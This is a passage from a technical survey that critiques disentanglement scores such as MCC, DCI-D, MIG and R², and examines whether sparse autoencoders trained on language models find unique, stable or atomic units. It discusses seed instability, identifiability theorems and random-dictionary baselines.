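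DCI-D fails differently, if it fails at all. With ten factors, it dropped to nearly zero for even moderately entangled encoders, whatever the correlation. Joshi and colleagues call this a false negative because the score no longer distinguishes an invertible mixture from a code that carries no information. That seems a little unfair, because a random mixture of ten factors *is* entangled, and Eastwood and Williams gave DCI a separate informativeness score to measure how much information the code carries about the factors. The experiments' measure of entanglement is also questionable. Joshi and colleagues use the condition number of the mixing matrix, the ratio of its largest to its smallest stretch. Any rotation has a condition number of 1, which they treat as no entanglement, but a 45° rotation mixes two factors completely.

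Correlation between factors lowers MIG even for a perfect encoder. When each code matches its factor exactly, the code for $z_2$ also carries information about the correlated factor $z_1$, which narrows the gap. For two yes-or-no factors that agree 90% of the time, a perfect encoder gets a MIG of 0.47. In the experiments with five or more factors, a perfect encoder's MIG fell from about 0.8 to 0.2 as the correlation rose from 0 to 0.99.

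*Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (2024) also found that MIG can't reach its maximum when the factors are strongly dependent, but it disagrees that a score should ignore correlation. It criticizes DCI's disentanglement and completeness scores for hardly reacting to dependence. It argues that a code that mixes strongly dependent factors still tracks its own factor well, because the other factors contain much the same information.

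Which view is right depends on how the codes are used. Mixing does little harm when someone only reads the codes, on data with the same correlations. But a mixed code gives wrong answers when someone deliberately changes one factor or when the correlation no longer holds in new data. A high score is misleading for these uses, and the first property suits them better.

### Dropped factors

Joshi and colleagues tested the second property by taking ten factors and keeping only some of them, each in its own code. The caption of the paper's summary figure doesn't match the detailed sections on how DCI-D responds to this or on how robust R² is. The detailed sections are more reliable because they contain the measurements.

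If the ten factors are independent, omitting any of them loses information. R² roughly equals the share of factors the encoder kept, so five codes out of ten give about 0.5. DCI-D also falls steadily. MCC stays at 1.0 even when only one code is left, because it is computed only over the pairs that can be formed. The bottom row of the circuit table shows this fault.

If one factor is a function of another, such as $z_2 = z_1^3$, the encoder can drop it without losing information. R² and DCI-D stayed near 1 with nine codes and fell only when more factors were missing, as the second property requires. MCC was again 1.0 throughout.

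If one factor depends on two others together, as voltage does on current and resistance, dropping it is also harmless, but every score failed in this case. R² and DCI-D penalised the omission because their predictors did not recover the missing factor from the two it depends on. In principle a flexible predictor with enough data should be able to do this, so the fault may lie partly in the predictors. The circuit is an easier case than a product of two quantities that both vary around zero, because resistance is always positive and varies by only a few per cent. Voltage is therefore nearly proportional to current, and a linear formula recovers more than 99% of the variance in voltage in the circuit table.

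Proposition 2 in the appendix seems to contradict the measurements for DCI-D. According to the proposition, with independent factors and unlimited data, DCI-D stays at 1 however many factors the encoder drops. The proof assumes that no code has any importance for a dropped factor. But some predictors, such as the usual random forests, rescale the importances for each factor to add up to 1, even when they reflect only noise. With five of ten factors dropped, each code would get an importance of 1 for its own factor and about 0.2 for each missing one, and DCI-D would be 0.35 instead of 1. The proposition and the measurements could therefore both be right, for different predictors.

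Redundancy can lower DCI-D even when the encoder outputs every factor exactly. If $z_2 = z_1^3$, the score drops because a flexible predictor can use either code for either factor. A linear predictor avoids this drop because each factor has a code that already predicts it perfectly, so the other code gets no weight. Joshi and colleagues attribute the linear predictor's result to $z_1$ and $z_1^3$ being uncorrelated for a Gaussian, but their correlation is 0.77.

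### Surplus codes and random codes

Trained models usually have more codes than the benchmark has factors. With twice as many codes as factors, DCI-D and MCC still separated entangled encoders from disentangled ones. At higher ratios, the scores began to diverge.

One encoder represents each factor with several codes of its own, as sine and cosine together represent an angle. The factors remain fully recoverable, and no code mixes factors. MCC can pair each factor with only one code, so it fell from about 0.85 with two codes per factor to about 0.65 with ten, while DCI-D stayed near 1.

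A random linear mixture had the opposite problem. Its DCI-D rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 codes per factor to 0.80 with ten, although every code still mixed the factors. This is probably because, among fifty random mixtures of five factors, a few happen to depend mostly on one factor. The predictors rely on those few, and the codes they don't use hardly count towards the average.

R² collapsed for a third encoder, whose codes were nonlinear functions of single factors plus some nonlinear mixtures. This limits how far R² can be called robust. It resists correlation and noise, but with only 50 samples and nonlinear codes, it varied more between repetitions than any other score.

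Only rescaled copies of the same codes left MCC, DCI-D and R² all unchanged. This result does not extend to MIG, which measures how much more informative the best code for a factor is than the second best. When Carbonneau and colleagues stored each factor in two identical codes, MIG was 0.0 because both codes were equally informative.

For the fourth property, Joshi and colleagues replaced the codes with random numbers. Any score above 0 is then an accident. These are their results for MCC with as many codes as factors, next to the values from an approximate formula that they derive:

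| Codes divided by samples | MCC of random codes | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 0.3 | 0.21 |
| 0.2 | about 0.5 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| 1.0 | about 0.95 | 0.68 |

When codes number half the samples, pure noise gets an MCC of 0.83. The mechanism is simple. In a small sample, two unrelated quantities have some correlation by chance, and MCC searches for the pairing with the highest total. With $m$ codes and $n$ samples, the best of $m$ chance correlations is roughly

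$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln m}{n}}.$$

The measured values are far above the formula. Joshi and colleagues attribute the gap to the approximation being loose when there are few codes and few samples, but that doesn't seem to explain all of it. The formula column corresponds to ten codes, so its third row has 20 samples. For that row, an exact calculation with Gaussian noise gives an average of about 0.42 for the best of ten chance correlations, and the average MCC can't exceed that. Some further step in the computation may have raised the measured values, but the direction of the effect is not in doubt.

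The formula also undermines the rule they draw from it, that MCC is unreliable once there is more than one code for every ten samples. It gives 0.48 for ten codes with 20 samples, but only 0.05 for a language model layer with 4,096 codes and 8,192 samples, which has the same ratio. For that layer with 300 samples, it gives 0.24. The number of samples matters much more than the ratio, so computing the score for random codes of the same size is safer than relying on a fixed threshold.

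R² stayed close to 0 in all these tests, because Joshi and colleagues fit the predictor on some samples and test it on others. DCI-D rose moderately when samples were scarce, but they consider it sound when samples are plentiful. Carbonneau and colleagues, however, had found that pure noise got a DCI-D above 0.3 even with eight factors and 20,000 samples, when the predictor was a *lasso*, a linear regression that pushes most of its weights to zero. The few weights that survive by chance make codes appear to encode a single factor each.

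### Scores that fail their own definition

Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke made a similar complaint earlier, in *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019). They required only that a score be high for every representation with the property it is meant to measure, and low for every other. Their running example is a set of rectangles with length and width as the factors. They mention that width and diagonal could also be the factors, but use length and width for the rest of the paper.

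Four of the five scores examined have counterexamples. The FactorVAE score is computed by holding one factor fixed and finding the code that varies least. Three codes that blend three factors almost evenly, such as $0.5z_1 + 0.4z_2 + 0.5z_3$, got a perfect 1. Fixing a factor lowers the variance of its least-varying code by only about 40 to 50%, but the score requires only that this code differ between factors.

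DCI-D can be too low or too high. Suppose there are eleven factors, and each code has 80% of its importance on its own factor and 2% on each of the other ten. DCI-D is then 0.6, which Sepliarskaia and colleagues consider too low for codes that each have one clear main factor. If the remaining 20% all fell on a single other factor, the score would be 0.79, so DCI-D is lower when the stray importance is spread thinly than when it is concentrated on one factor. In their other example, one code captures one factor perfectly, while a second code barely captures anything. The score is still 0.957, because the weighting gives the second code almost no influence. Proposition 2 of Joshi and colleagues relies on the same weighting.

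MIG was the only score to pass, but the proof assumes that a code for one factor carries almost no information about the others. That assumption is false when the factors are correlated, which explains how MIG could pass in 2019 and fail the first property in 2026.

Mahon, Shah and Lukasiewicz (2023), in *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics*, found a fault in how scores match codes to factors. Most scores match each factor to its best code separately, so one code can represent two factors. Their example has blue and yellow squares and circles in equal numbers. One code is noise. Another is 0 for blue squares, 1 for yellow circles, and 0 or 1 with equal probability for the rest, so it predicts colour and shape with 75% accuracy each.

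Suppose the second code improves and now reveals the shape with 70% accuracy. The model has moved closer to one code per factor, but MIG drops from 0.19 to 0.13 because the second-best code for shape is now more informative. SAP and DCI drop too. Mahon and colleagues fix this by matching all factors at once, each to a different code. MCC, which they don't discuss, already does this, and is better designed than the other metrics in this respect.

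They also point out that scores computed from one code at a time miss information that several codes hold jointly. Suppose two codes are random bits, and a factor is 1 exactly when the bits differ. Neither bit alone gives any information about the factor, but together they determine it. The voltage problem has the same form, with factors in place of codes.

### From built encoders to trained ones

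A hand-built encoder can show that a score can fail, but not how often it does in practice. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out noisy encoders and discrete factors. Both are common, since a VAE adds noise to its codes and the shapes in dSprites are discrete. Their correlated factors are also related only linearly.

Mahon and colleagues offer some evidence that trained models spread information about a factor over many codes. For a β-VAE trained on 3DShapes, a small network that used all the codes predicted the factors with 99.8% accuracy. Accuracy using only the single code matched to each factor was 19.9%, after a correction for guessing. When they removed that code, the network's accuracy fell by only 8 percentage points. The result doesn't show whether the codes encode a factor jointly or duplicate the same information.

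Even when the encoder is built by hand, someone still has to choose the factors. Suppose log width and log height are Gaussian with equal variances and a correlation of 0.9, because wide panes tend to be tall. Log area and log aspect ratio are then exactly independent. An encoder that outputs them is the 45° rotation in the table above, and its MCC against width and height is 0.60. Someone who expects factors to be independent would choose area and aspect ratio instead, give that encoder a perfect score, and call the encoder for width and height entangled.

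## Sparse autoencoders and the search for basic units in language models

Nobody has listed the underlying factors for a language model, as people have for dSprites and the resistor circuit. A language model is a network that predicts the next word or word fragment (*token*) of a text. At every token, each of its layers computes hundreds or thousands of numbers, called *activations*. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study what happens inside trained networks, want to break these activations into meaningful parts. Individual activations are poor candidates for these parts because one activation often responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation is that the network represents more concepts than it has activations, and stores each concept as a direction in the space of activations.

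### A few directions at a time

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to find those directions. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe it in two steps. An encoder turns the activations $x$ into a long list of numbers $f_i(x)$, most of them zero, and a decoder uses these to rebuild $x$ as a weighted sum of directions $d_i$:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i.$$

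The function $\sigma$ sets negative or small values to zero. The directions form the *dictionary*. A direction and its number together make up a *unit* (many papers say latent or feature), and a unit is active when its number isn't zero. In the standard version, training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat x \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i(x)|,$$

where the second term is the sparsity penalty. All directions must have length 1, since otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty by using longer directions and smaller numbers. The popular *TopK* version needs no penalty, because it keeps the $k$ largest numbers and sets the rest to zero.

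A dictionary usually has many more directions than $x$ has coordinates, so infinitely many weighted sums can reproduce the same $x$. Sparsity, the preference for few active units, is the inductive bias used to select among them.

Many researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders would lead to *canonical* units, which Leask and colleagues define as unique (there is only one such set), complete (the set leaves nothing out) and atomic (no unit splits into smaller ones). In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) explain that a full list of a model's features might make it possible to verify safety claims, such as that the model will never lie.

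### Eight dictionaries for one layer

Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs, ranging from 768 to 98,304 units, on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. To compare two sizes, they *stitched* units from the larger SAE into the smaller one.

1. For each unit in the larger SAE, find the most similar direction in the smaller one, measured by the cosine of the angle between them.
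2. If the cosine is below 0.7, call the unit *novel* and add it to the smaller SAE.
3. Otherwise the smaller SAE already covers similar information, and adding the unit would count that information twice. Swap it for its counterparts instead.

Both kinds of step improved the reconstruction on average, and Leask and colleagues used them to go from 768 units to 12,288 in four stages. The 1,536-unit SAE had 657 units unlike any in the smallest one. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. When this unit was active, the small SAE's error was 0.59 higher than on other text, while the larger SAE's was 0.29 higher. The small dictionary was therefore incomplete. The error kept falling over all eight sizes, from 2.72 to 1.14, with no sign of a size at which a dictionary is complete.

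Some units in the larger SAEs looked like combinations of several smaller units. To test this, Leask and colleagues took the 49,152 directions of one SAE as data and trained a second SAE on them. This *meta-SAE* had 2,304 units and used about four of them to represent each direction. It broke the direction for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, Germany and words that begin with a capital E. Given descriptions of a unit's parts, a language model picked the matching unit out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the units of an ordinary SAE of similar size.

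This is good evidence that large dictionaries contain many combinations, but weaker evidence about which units are basic. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance of the directions, and the rest may include whatever separates Einstein from other famous German scientists. Also, if one direction is a sum of others, the others aren't necessarily more fundamental. A rectangle's log area is the sum of its log width and log height, but its log width is also a combination of its log area and log aspect ratio.

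### Six units or nine

Leask and colleagues use coloured shapes to explain the combinations. Suppose each input to a network is a single circle, square or triangle in red, green or blue. The network has one direction for each colour and one for each shape, and it represents a blue square as the sum of the "blue" and "square" directions. A small SAE might learn these six directions, while a larger one might learn nine, one for each combination of colour and shape.

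Both dictionaries reproduce all nine inputs perfectly, so the reconstruction error can't separate them. The sparsity penalty can. If the six directions are perpendicular and have length 1, "blue" plus "square" has length $\sqrt 2$, and the definitions give these values:

| Dictionary | Units | Active per input | Sum of the active numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours and shapes | 6 | 2 | 2.00 |
| Combinations | 9 | 1 | 1.41 |

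The penalty favours the combinations as soon as the dictionary has enough units to represent them. With only six units, the SAE has to find something else. The result therefore depends on the penalty and the dictionary size, both of which the researcher chose. Both descriptions are correct, just as a toy shop might list nine kinds of block while the factory that paints them works with three colours and three shapes.

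Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, shows that this holds beyond the example. He derives conditions that any optimal solution of the standard objective must meet, and one of them is that a unit never turns on only while another is active. This explains an observation that had puzzled researchers. A small SAE had one unit for base64, a way of writing data as text, and a larger SAE replaced it with three, for digits, letters and encoded ASCII characters in base64. If the larger SAE had kept the general unit and added specific ones, "digits in base64" would be active only together with "base64". Merging the two into a single direction does better on the objective, as with the blue square.

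Dorrell finds that, in the limit of very wide dictionaries, every distinct direction in the data gets its own unit. His analysis concerns the ideal solution, which a real encoder may not reach. Still, we can infer little from a unit splitting about whether the network has a general concept of base64, since the objective would split the unit either way.

### Unique codes and unique dictionaries

A claim that sparse representations are unique could mean that each $x$ has only one sparse representation in a given dictionary, or that only one dictionary fits the data. The first can be true even if several dictionaries fit the data.

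The *spark* of a dictionary settles the first question. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, define it as the size of the smallest set of directions that is linearly dependent, which means that some weighted sum of them, with no weight equal to zero, cancels out:

$$\operatorname{spark}(D) = \min\{\lVert z \rVert_0 : Dz = 0,\; z \neq 0\}.$$

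The columns of $D$ are the directions, and $\lVert z \rVert_0$ is the number of non-zero entries in $z$. If the spark is greater than $2m$, every $x$ has at most one code with $m$ active units. Subtracting two different codes for the same $x$ would give a combination of at most $2m$ directions that sums to zero, which is impossible under this condition.

The six colour and shape directions are independent, so their codes are always unique. The nine combinations are not independent, because

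$$\text{red circle} + \text{blue square} = \text{red square} + \text{blue circle}.$$

No smaller set cancels out, so the spark is 4. With one active unit per input, the condition holds because 4 is greater than 2. With two, it fails, and an input that contains a red circle and a blue square does have two codes. If each input contains only one shape, both dictionaries satisfy the spark condition, so it can't be used to choose between them.

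For the second question, *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) adapts a theorem from the older field of dictionary learning. Suppose two dictionaries of the same size both meet the spark condition, and both reproduce the data exactly with at most $k$ active units per sample. If the data are varied enough, the dictionaries are identical up to the order and scale of their directions. The theorem applies only to dictionaries of the same size and with the same $k$, so it does not cover a comparison between six units with two active and nine units with one active.

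Even the six-unit dictionary isn't unique for the coloured shapes. Adding any small vector $v$ to all three colour directions and subtracting it from all three shape directions leaves every sum of a colour and a shape unchanged. The new directions are still independent, so the codes are as unique as before, but the dictionary is different. The new dictionary would not fit the data if the strengths of colour and shape varied separately.

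The theorem guarantees that a suitable set of $k\binom{K}{k}^2$ samples has enough variety, where $K$ is the number of units and $k$ is the number active. For $K = 6$ and $k = 2$, that is 450 samples. For a dictionary of 4,096 units with 40 active, a size researchers use, it is about $10^{195}$. This number is sufficient but may not be necessary, so far fewer samples may be enough, though the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The theorem also assumes perfect reconstruction, which SAEs don't achieve on real activations.

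Song and colleagues argue that TopK training nevertheless pushes an SAE towards the theorem's conditions. They tested this on artificial data built from 16 random directions in eight dimensions, with three active at a time. They scored the learned directions with a version of MCC that uses cosines between directions instead of correlations between codes. TopK SAEs scored 0.97 against the true directions and standard SAEs 0.63. (In only eight dimensions, the best pairing of two random sets of 16 directions already averages about 0.6, so the standard SAEs had learned next to nothing about the true ones.)

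### Same data, different seed

Paulo and Belrose tested uniqueness on real language models. They trained two TopK SAEs, each with 32,768 units, on Pythia-160M, a small open language model. They used the same text in the same order for both and changed only the random seed for the initial weights. They then paired the units of one SAE with those of the other, one to one, to maximise the average similarity. They did this once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions, and counted a unit as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each case.

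Only 42% of the units were shared. Even among nine SAEs, about 35% of the units in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the others. When SAEs with 131,000 units were trained on Llama 3 8B, a larger model from Meta, 30% of the units were shared. SAEs overlapped less when they had more units or more active units per input, and more when they were trained for longer.

Some of the unshared units were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. Its assigned partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and responded to fragments of longer words. A single run therefore seems to miss units that people would find meaningful.

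Song and colleagues are more optimistic, reporting an average cosine similarity of about 0.80 between matched units in TopK SAEs trained on a language model. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because if half the units match perfectly and the other half have a cosine similarity of 0.6, the average is 0.80, but only half are shared by Paulo and Belrose's standard. Dictionary size also matters. The studies do disagree about architecture, since Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with the standard penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity.

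In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the stable units carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and predict the next token, while the unstable ones mostly responded to rare surface details of the text. Individual unstable units did not reappear across runs, but the subspaces they jointly filled did. As with the rotated Gaussian cloud, different runs find the same region but produce different axes in it. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists both instability across seeds and identifiability among the problems of SAEs.

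### Making the runs agree

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that two SAEs can have the same dictionary and the same reconstruction error but activate different units for the same input, so stable directions don't guarantee stable activations. In the example of the nine combinations, given a red circle together with a blue square, one encoder could activate the units for "red circle" and "blue square", and another could activate those for "red square" and "blue circle".

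Their main theorem gives conditions under which both the directions and the codes of two SAEs must nearly agree, up to order and sign.

- The reconstruction error is low for practically all inputs.
- Whenever one pools the active units of two inputs, the directions of those units are close to perpendicular. Nelson and colleagues express this as $(1-\delta)\lVert z \rVert^2 \le \lVert Dz \rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert z \rVert^2$ for every $z$ that uses only these units, with a small $\delta$.
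- Units occur in varied company, so that no two always appear together.
- The strengths of the active units vary.

The second condition is related to the spark condition but stricter, and one can check it on data. It can also conflict with sparsity. The colour and shape directions fully satisfy it, while "red circle" and "red square" have a cosine of 0.5. A penalty on overlap would therefore favour six units, whereas the penalty on activity favours nine.

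Nelson and colleagues made three changes to a TopK SAE. They allowed negative activations, so one direction can represent two opposites, then added a penalty on overlap, and finally replaced the single-step encoder with one that refines its output over five steps. The table shows agreement between runs with 4,096 units each. "Directions" is the average cosine similarity after pairing, and "active" is the share of units active in either run that are active in both.

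| SAE | Artificial data: directions | Artificial data: active | Pythia-160M: directions | Pythia-160M: active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| Negative numbers allowed | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| Overlap penalty added | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| Five-step encoder added | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

On artificial data, the full method made the runs almost identical. Part of that gain came from the data, which contain negative strengths that an ordinary TopK SAE can't express with one unit. On the language model, only the first change clearly helped. With 40 active units per run, it raised the number shared between runs from roughly 23 to 31. The full method had the lowest reconstruction error, but its runs agreed less than those of the plain TopK SAE. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of training the full method. On DINOv2, an image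 model, the version with the overlap penalty had the most consistent active units, at 0.59 against 0.52 for TopK.

Wang and colleagues also tried to fix the order of the units. Their training method rebuilds the activations from the first unit alone, then the first two, and so on through the full list, so the most useful units have to come first. They state a theorem for data generated by a true dictionary with spark above $2m$, where each sample has $m$ active units with non-negative strengths. Under these assumptions, if the true units are ordered by how often they occur, the best solution under this training objective recovers all of them in that order.

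The theorem seems to need a further condition, because the objective rewards strength as well as frequency. Suppose one unit occurs in ten samples with strength 1, and a second, perpendicular to it, occurs in five other samples with strength 2. Keeping only the first unit leaves a squared error of 20, while keeping only the second leaves 10, so the rarer unit comes first in the ordering. In the artificial data, all units had strengths from the same distribution, so this problem didn't arise. With 100 true directions in 80 dimensions, the ordered SAE reached an average cosine similarity of 0.81 with the true directions, compared with 0.48 for an ordinary SAE.

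On Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, Wang and colleagues compared their ordered SAE with *Matryoshka* SAEs, which order units in groups rather than one by one. The ordered SAE's leading units were more stable, but this advantage disappeared somewhere between the first 1,024 and the first 2,048 units, and over the whole dictionary of 4,096 the ordered SAE was less stable.

### Dictionaries of random directions

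If very different dictionaries perform a task equally well, good performance can't show that one of them contains the right units. To test whether this problem affects SAEs, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues trained SAEs with some parts frozen at random values or kept close to them (*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, February 2026). One baseline had frozen decoder directions, another had a frozen encoder, and a third could adjust its decoder directions as long as each kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

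They trained these on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, with 32 times as many units as dimensions, and compared them with fully trained SAEs:

| Test | Baselines | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| How well descriptions predict a unit's activity | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting known concepts from a few units | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

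The third baseline is only partly random, because a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any other direction that training favours. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, unrelated directions have cosines near 0. The two fully frozen baselines are therefore the cleaner comparison. Even so, the small gaps show that these tests are a poor guide to whether an SAE has found particular directions, since two independent random dictionaries would have almost no units in common.

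Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. When all directions were equally common, three of four SAE types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions, and one found only 3. The fourth, TopK, found 99.9%. When some directions were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK found 43% and the others 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. So an SAE can miss the true units even when they exist and the researcher has set the right dictionary size and sparsity.

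### Atomic at which level?

In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (October 2026), Zhang and Wang ask what a dictionary should achieve before asking how to score it. They answer that its units should serve as *atomic interpretable units*, basic coordinates that an explanation can refer to without splitting them further. From this they derive five criteria: no two units stand for the same concept, every concept has a unit, each unit stands for one concept, no unit is idle, and few units are active at once.

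The first four criteria compare the units with a set of concepts, and Zhang and Wang say that this set must be fixed at a stated level of detail. They are right to require this, because atomicity is relative to the list of concepts, just as disentanglement is relative to a factorisation. If the concepts are three colours and three shapes, the six-unit dictionary passes, and the unit for "blue square" fails because it stands for two concepts. But if the concepts are the nine kinds of block, the nine-unit dictionary passes and the unit for "blue" fails.

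Nobody has a list of the basic units in a real language model, so Zhang and Wang use indirect tests. A language model writes a description of an SAE unit, and a judge uses it to rank three passages by how strongly they activate the unit. Across more than 600 SAEs, the units that contributed most to the activations did slightly worse than the rest: the judge ranked all three passages correctly 61.8% of the time for these units and 64.1% for the others. The top contributors also had more near-duplicates, with a median of 1.64 times as many as the average active unit.

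Some duplicates had nearly the same decoder direction but responded in different contexts, a pattern that Zhang and Wang call *feature sharding*. For example, an SAE might have several units for colour, each responding only in a certain kind of sentence. The SAE would still score well on reconstruction and sparsity, even though its dictionary contained fewer distinct directions than units.

### What agreement is evidence of

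Researchers can measure agreement between runs without knowing the true units, which makes it attractive. In Song and colleagues' artificial experiment, agreement rose and fell with recovery of the true directions, and they propose it as a substitute measure when those directions are unknown. But the SAE in that experiment had the right number of units and the right sparsity. In Wang and colleagues' artificial data, ordinary SAEs had an average cosine similarity of 0.57 with one another and only 0.48 with the true directions, so different runs shared some of their errors.

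Runs can also agree for reasons unrelated to the network under study. If every run froze its decoder at the same random directions, agreement would be perfect. A milder form of this effect may be present in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs. Its developers told Paulo and Belrose that all the SAEs started from the same seed, which may have contributed to the good results other researchers had when comparing them across layers.

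The coloured shapes are the harder case because the SAEs would genuinely agree. Well-trained SAEs with nine units would all learn the nine combinations of colour and shape, whatever the seed. This would show that the data, the penalty and the dictionary size together determine what the SAEs learn, but not that "blue square" is more basic than "blue".

Nelson and colleagues call stability a "bare minimum" and write that two SAEs proposing different mechanisms "surely cannot both be correct". This follows if there is one true mechanism in terms of units, which they say interpretability research assumes. Without that assumption, two dictionaries can both be correct descriptions, like the two lists for the resistor. There may also be something to find even when dictionaries disagree, since the disagreement may come from poor training or from a subspace that is real but has no preferred axes.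 It would be better to report such a subspace as a single block, as with free rotation in three dimensions.

The first section's test was whether a complete record of how the data arose would settle the matter. Researchers with access to a language model have that record, since they can read every weight and activation. It doesn't include a list of units, so they need another criterion, and a reasonable one is how the rest of the network uses a direction. If later layers react to blue in the same way whatever the shape, that is a reason to count "blue" as a unit. If some later layer reacts specifically to blue squares, that is a reason to count "blue square" as a unit too, and both could be true of the same network.

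Zhang and Wang ran a small test of this kind on two units of a Pythia-160M SAE. One unit responds to "the" and the other to possessives such as "whose". They were active 316 and 57 times respectively, but only 7 times together. Their decoder directions had a cosine of 0.74. When Zhang and Wang added each direction to the activations in 18 prompts where neither unit was active, the effects on the model's output were nearly parallel (cosine 0.94), so the later layers responded to the two units almost as if they were one.

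## Measuring without a single answer key

An encoder can get a low disentanglement score and still meet an identifiability guarantee. For example, an encoder that outputs log area and log aspect ratio has an MCC of only 0.71 against log width and log height, but it recovers them up to an affine map. The easiest improvement is to state which transformations count as success, then choose a score that accepts those and no others.

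### Matching the score to the claim

| What counts as success | Score that fits |
|---|---|
| The factors in any order, each rescaled | MCC with Pearson correlation |
| A separate invertible change of each factor | MCC with Spearman correlation, or DCI-D with a flexible predictor |
| Any invertible affine map | R² |
| Any invertible map | Accuracy of a flexible predictor |

The table assumes independent factors and as many codes as factors. For correlated factors, Joshi and colleagues recommend R² in their checklist. The recommendation is sound within limits, but R² measures something different and can't show whether each code tracks one factor.

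It also helps to report how much the codes know about the factors separately from how well the two line up. DCI already does this with its informativeness score. In DCI-ES, Eastwood and colleagues add *size*, the number of factors divided by the number of codes, and *explicitness*, which measures how easily a predictor can get at the information. To compute explicitness, they train predictors of increasing capacity (deeper trees, say, or wider networks) and plot the error against the capacity. Let $A$ be the area between this curve and the lowest error that the representation ever reaches. Then

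$$E = 1 - \frac{A}{\tfrac12 (\kappa_T - \kappa_1)(\ell_b - \ell^*)},$$

where $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_T$ are the smallest and largest capacities, $\ell_b$ is the error of a guess that ignores the codes, and $\ell^*$ is the best possible error. Suppose the capacities run from 1 to 5, guessing has an error of 1, and the predictors have errors of 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0 and 0. The area is 0.5 and the denominator is 2, so $E$ is 0.75.

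Explicitness, $E$, is 1 if the simplest predictor does as well as any other. Random codes also score 1, because every predictor does equally badly with them, so explicitness means little without informativeness. If both scores are 1 and the simplest predictor is linear, the codes are an invertible linear map of the factors.

Eastwood and colleagues tried the scores on photographs of a robotic arm from MPI3D. With neural networks as predictors, the results included these:

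| Codes | Disentanglement | Informativeness | Explicitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| True factors plus noise | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| True factors, evenly mixed | 0.13 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| β-VAE | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| Raw pixels | 0.22 | 0.99 | 0.82 |

A single number would hide the difference between the first two rows, where one encoder has lost information and the other has only mixed it. The main weakness is that the scores depend on the predictor. With random forests instead of networks, the explicitness of the mixed factors dropped from 1.00 to 0.72, because a tree splits on one code at a time and can't easily undo a mixture. The disentanglement of the raw pixels rose from 0.22 to 0.84, about twice the β-VAE's 0.39 with the same predictor, although few people would call raw pixels a disentangled representation.

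Zhang and Sugiyama (2023), in *Enriching Disentanglement*, avoid some of this arbitrariness by writing down the property first and deriving the score from it. Let $h$ be the map from factors to codes. It is *informative* if different factor values always get different codes. It is *modular* if it is a *product function*, which means that each block of codes depends only on its own factor. They then translate the logic into arithmetic:

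- "equals" becomes a distance,
- "and" becomes a sum,
- "for all" becomes a maximum, a sum or a mean,
- "there exists" becomes the smallest value that one can achieve.

Modularity is now measured by the distance from $h$ to the nearest product function. For example, suppose four rectangles have every combination of log width $z_1$ and log height $z_2$ equal to −1 or 1, and an encoder outputs $z_1 + z_2$ and $z_2 - z_1$. The best approximation of the first code that uses only the width is $z_1$, which leaves a mean squared error of 1 out of a variance of 2. Approximating the second code from the height gives the same numbers, so half the variance of the codes comes from the wrong factor. The encoder is still fully informative, because each rectangle gets a different pair of codes. An encoder that outputs 0 for every rectangle is perfectly modular but uninformative.

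Zhang and Sugiyama prove that a distance of zero guarantees the property. But if the definition contains an "if", an encoder can have the property and still have a nonzero distance. For example, "if two codes are equal, the factors are equal" becomes a penalty whenever two codes are closer together than their factors. An encoder that halves every factor is therefore penalized, even though it loses no information. Defining informativeness instead as "there exists a function that recovers the factors from the codes" avoids the problem.

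Careful definitions like these specify what a score means once someone has supplied the factors, but they don't help decide whether those factors should be width and height or area and aspect ratio.

### One encoder, two lists

If both lists are legitimate, one can score the encoder against both. For the Gaussian rectangles, with every quantity on a logarithmic scale, MCC comes out as follows. (The numbers follow from the definition.)

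| Codes | Against width and height | Against area and aspect ratio | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width; height | 1 | 0.71 | 1 |
| Area; aspect ratio | 0.71 | 1 | 1 |
| Width; aspect ratio | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Width and height axes turned by 22.5° | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

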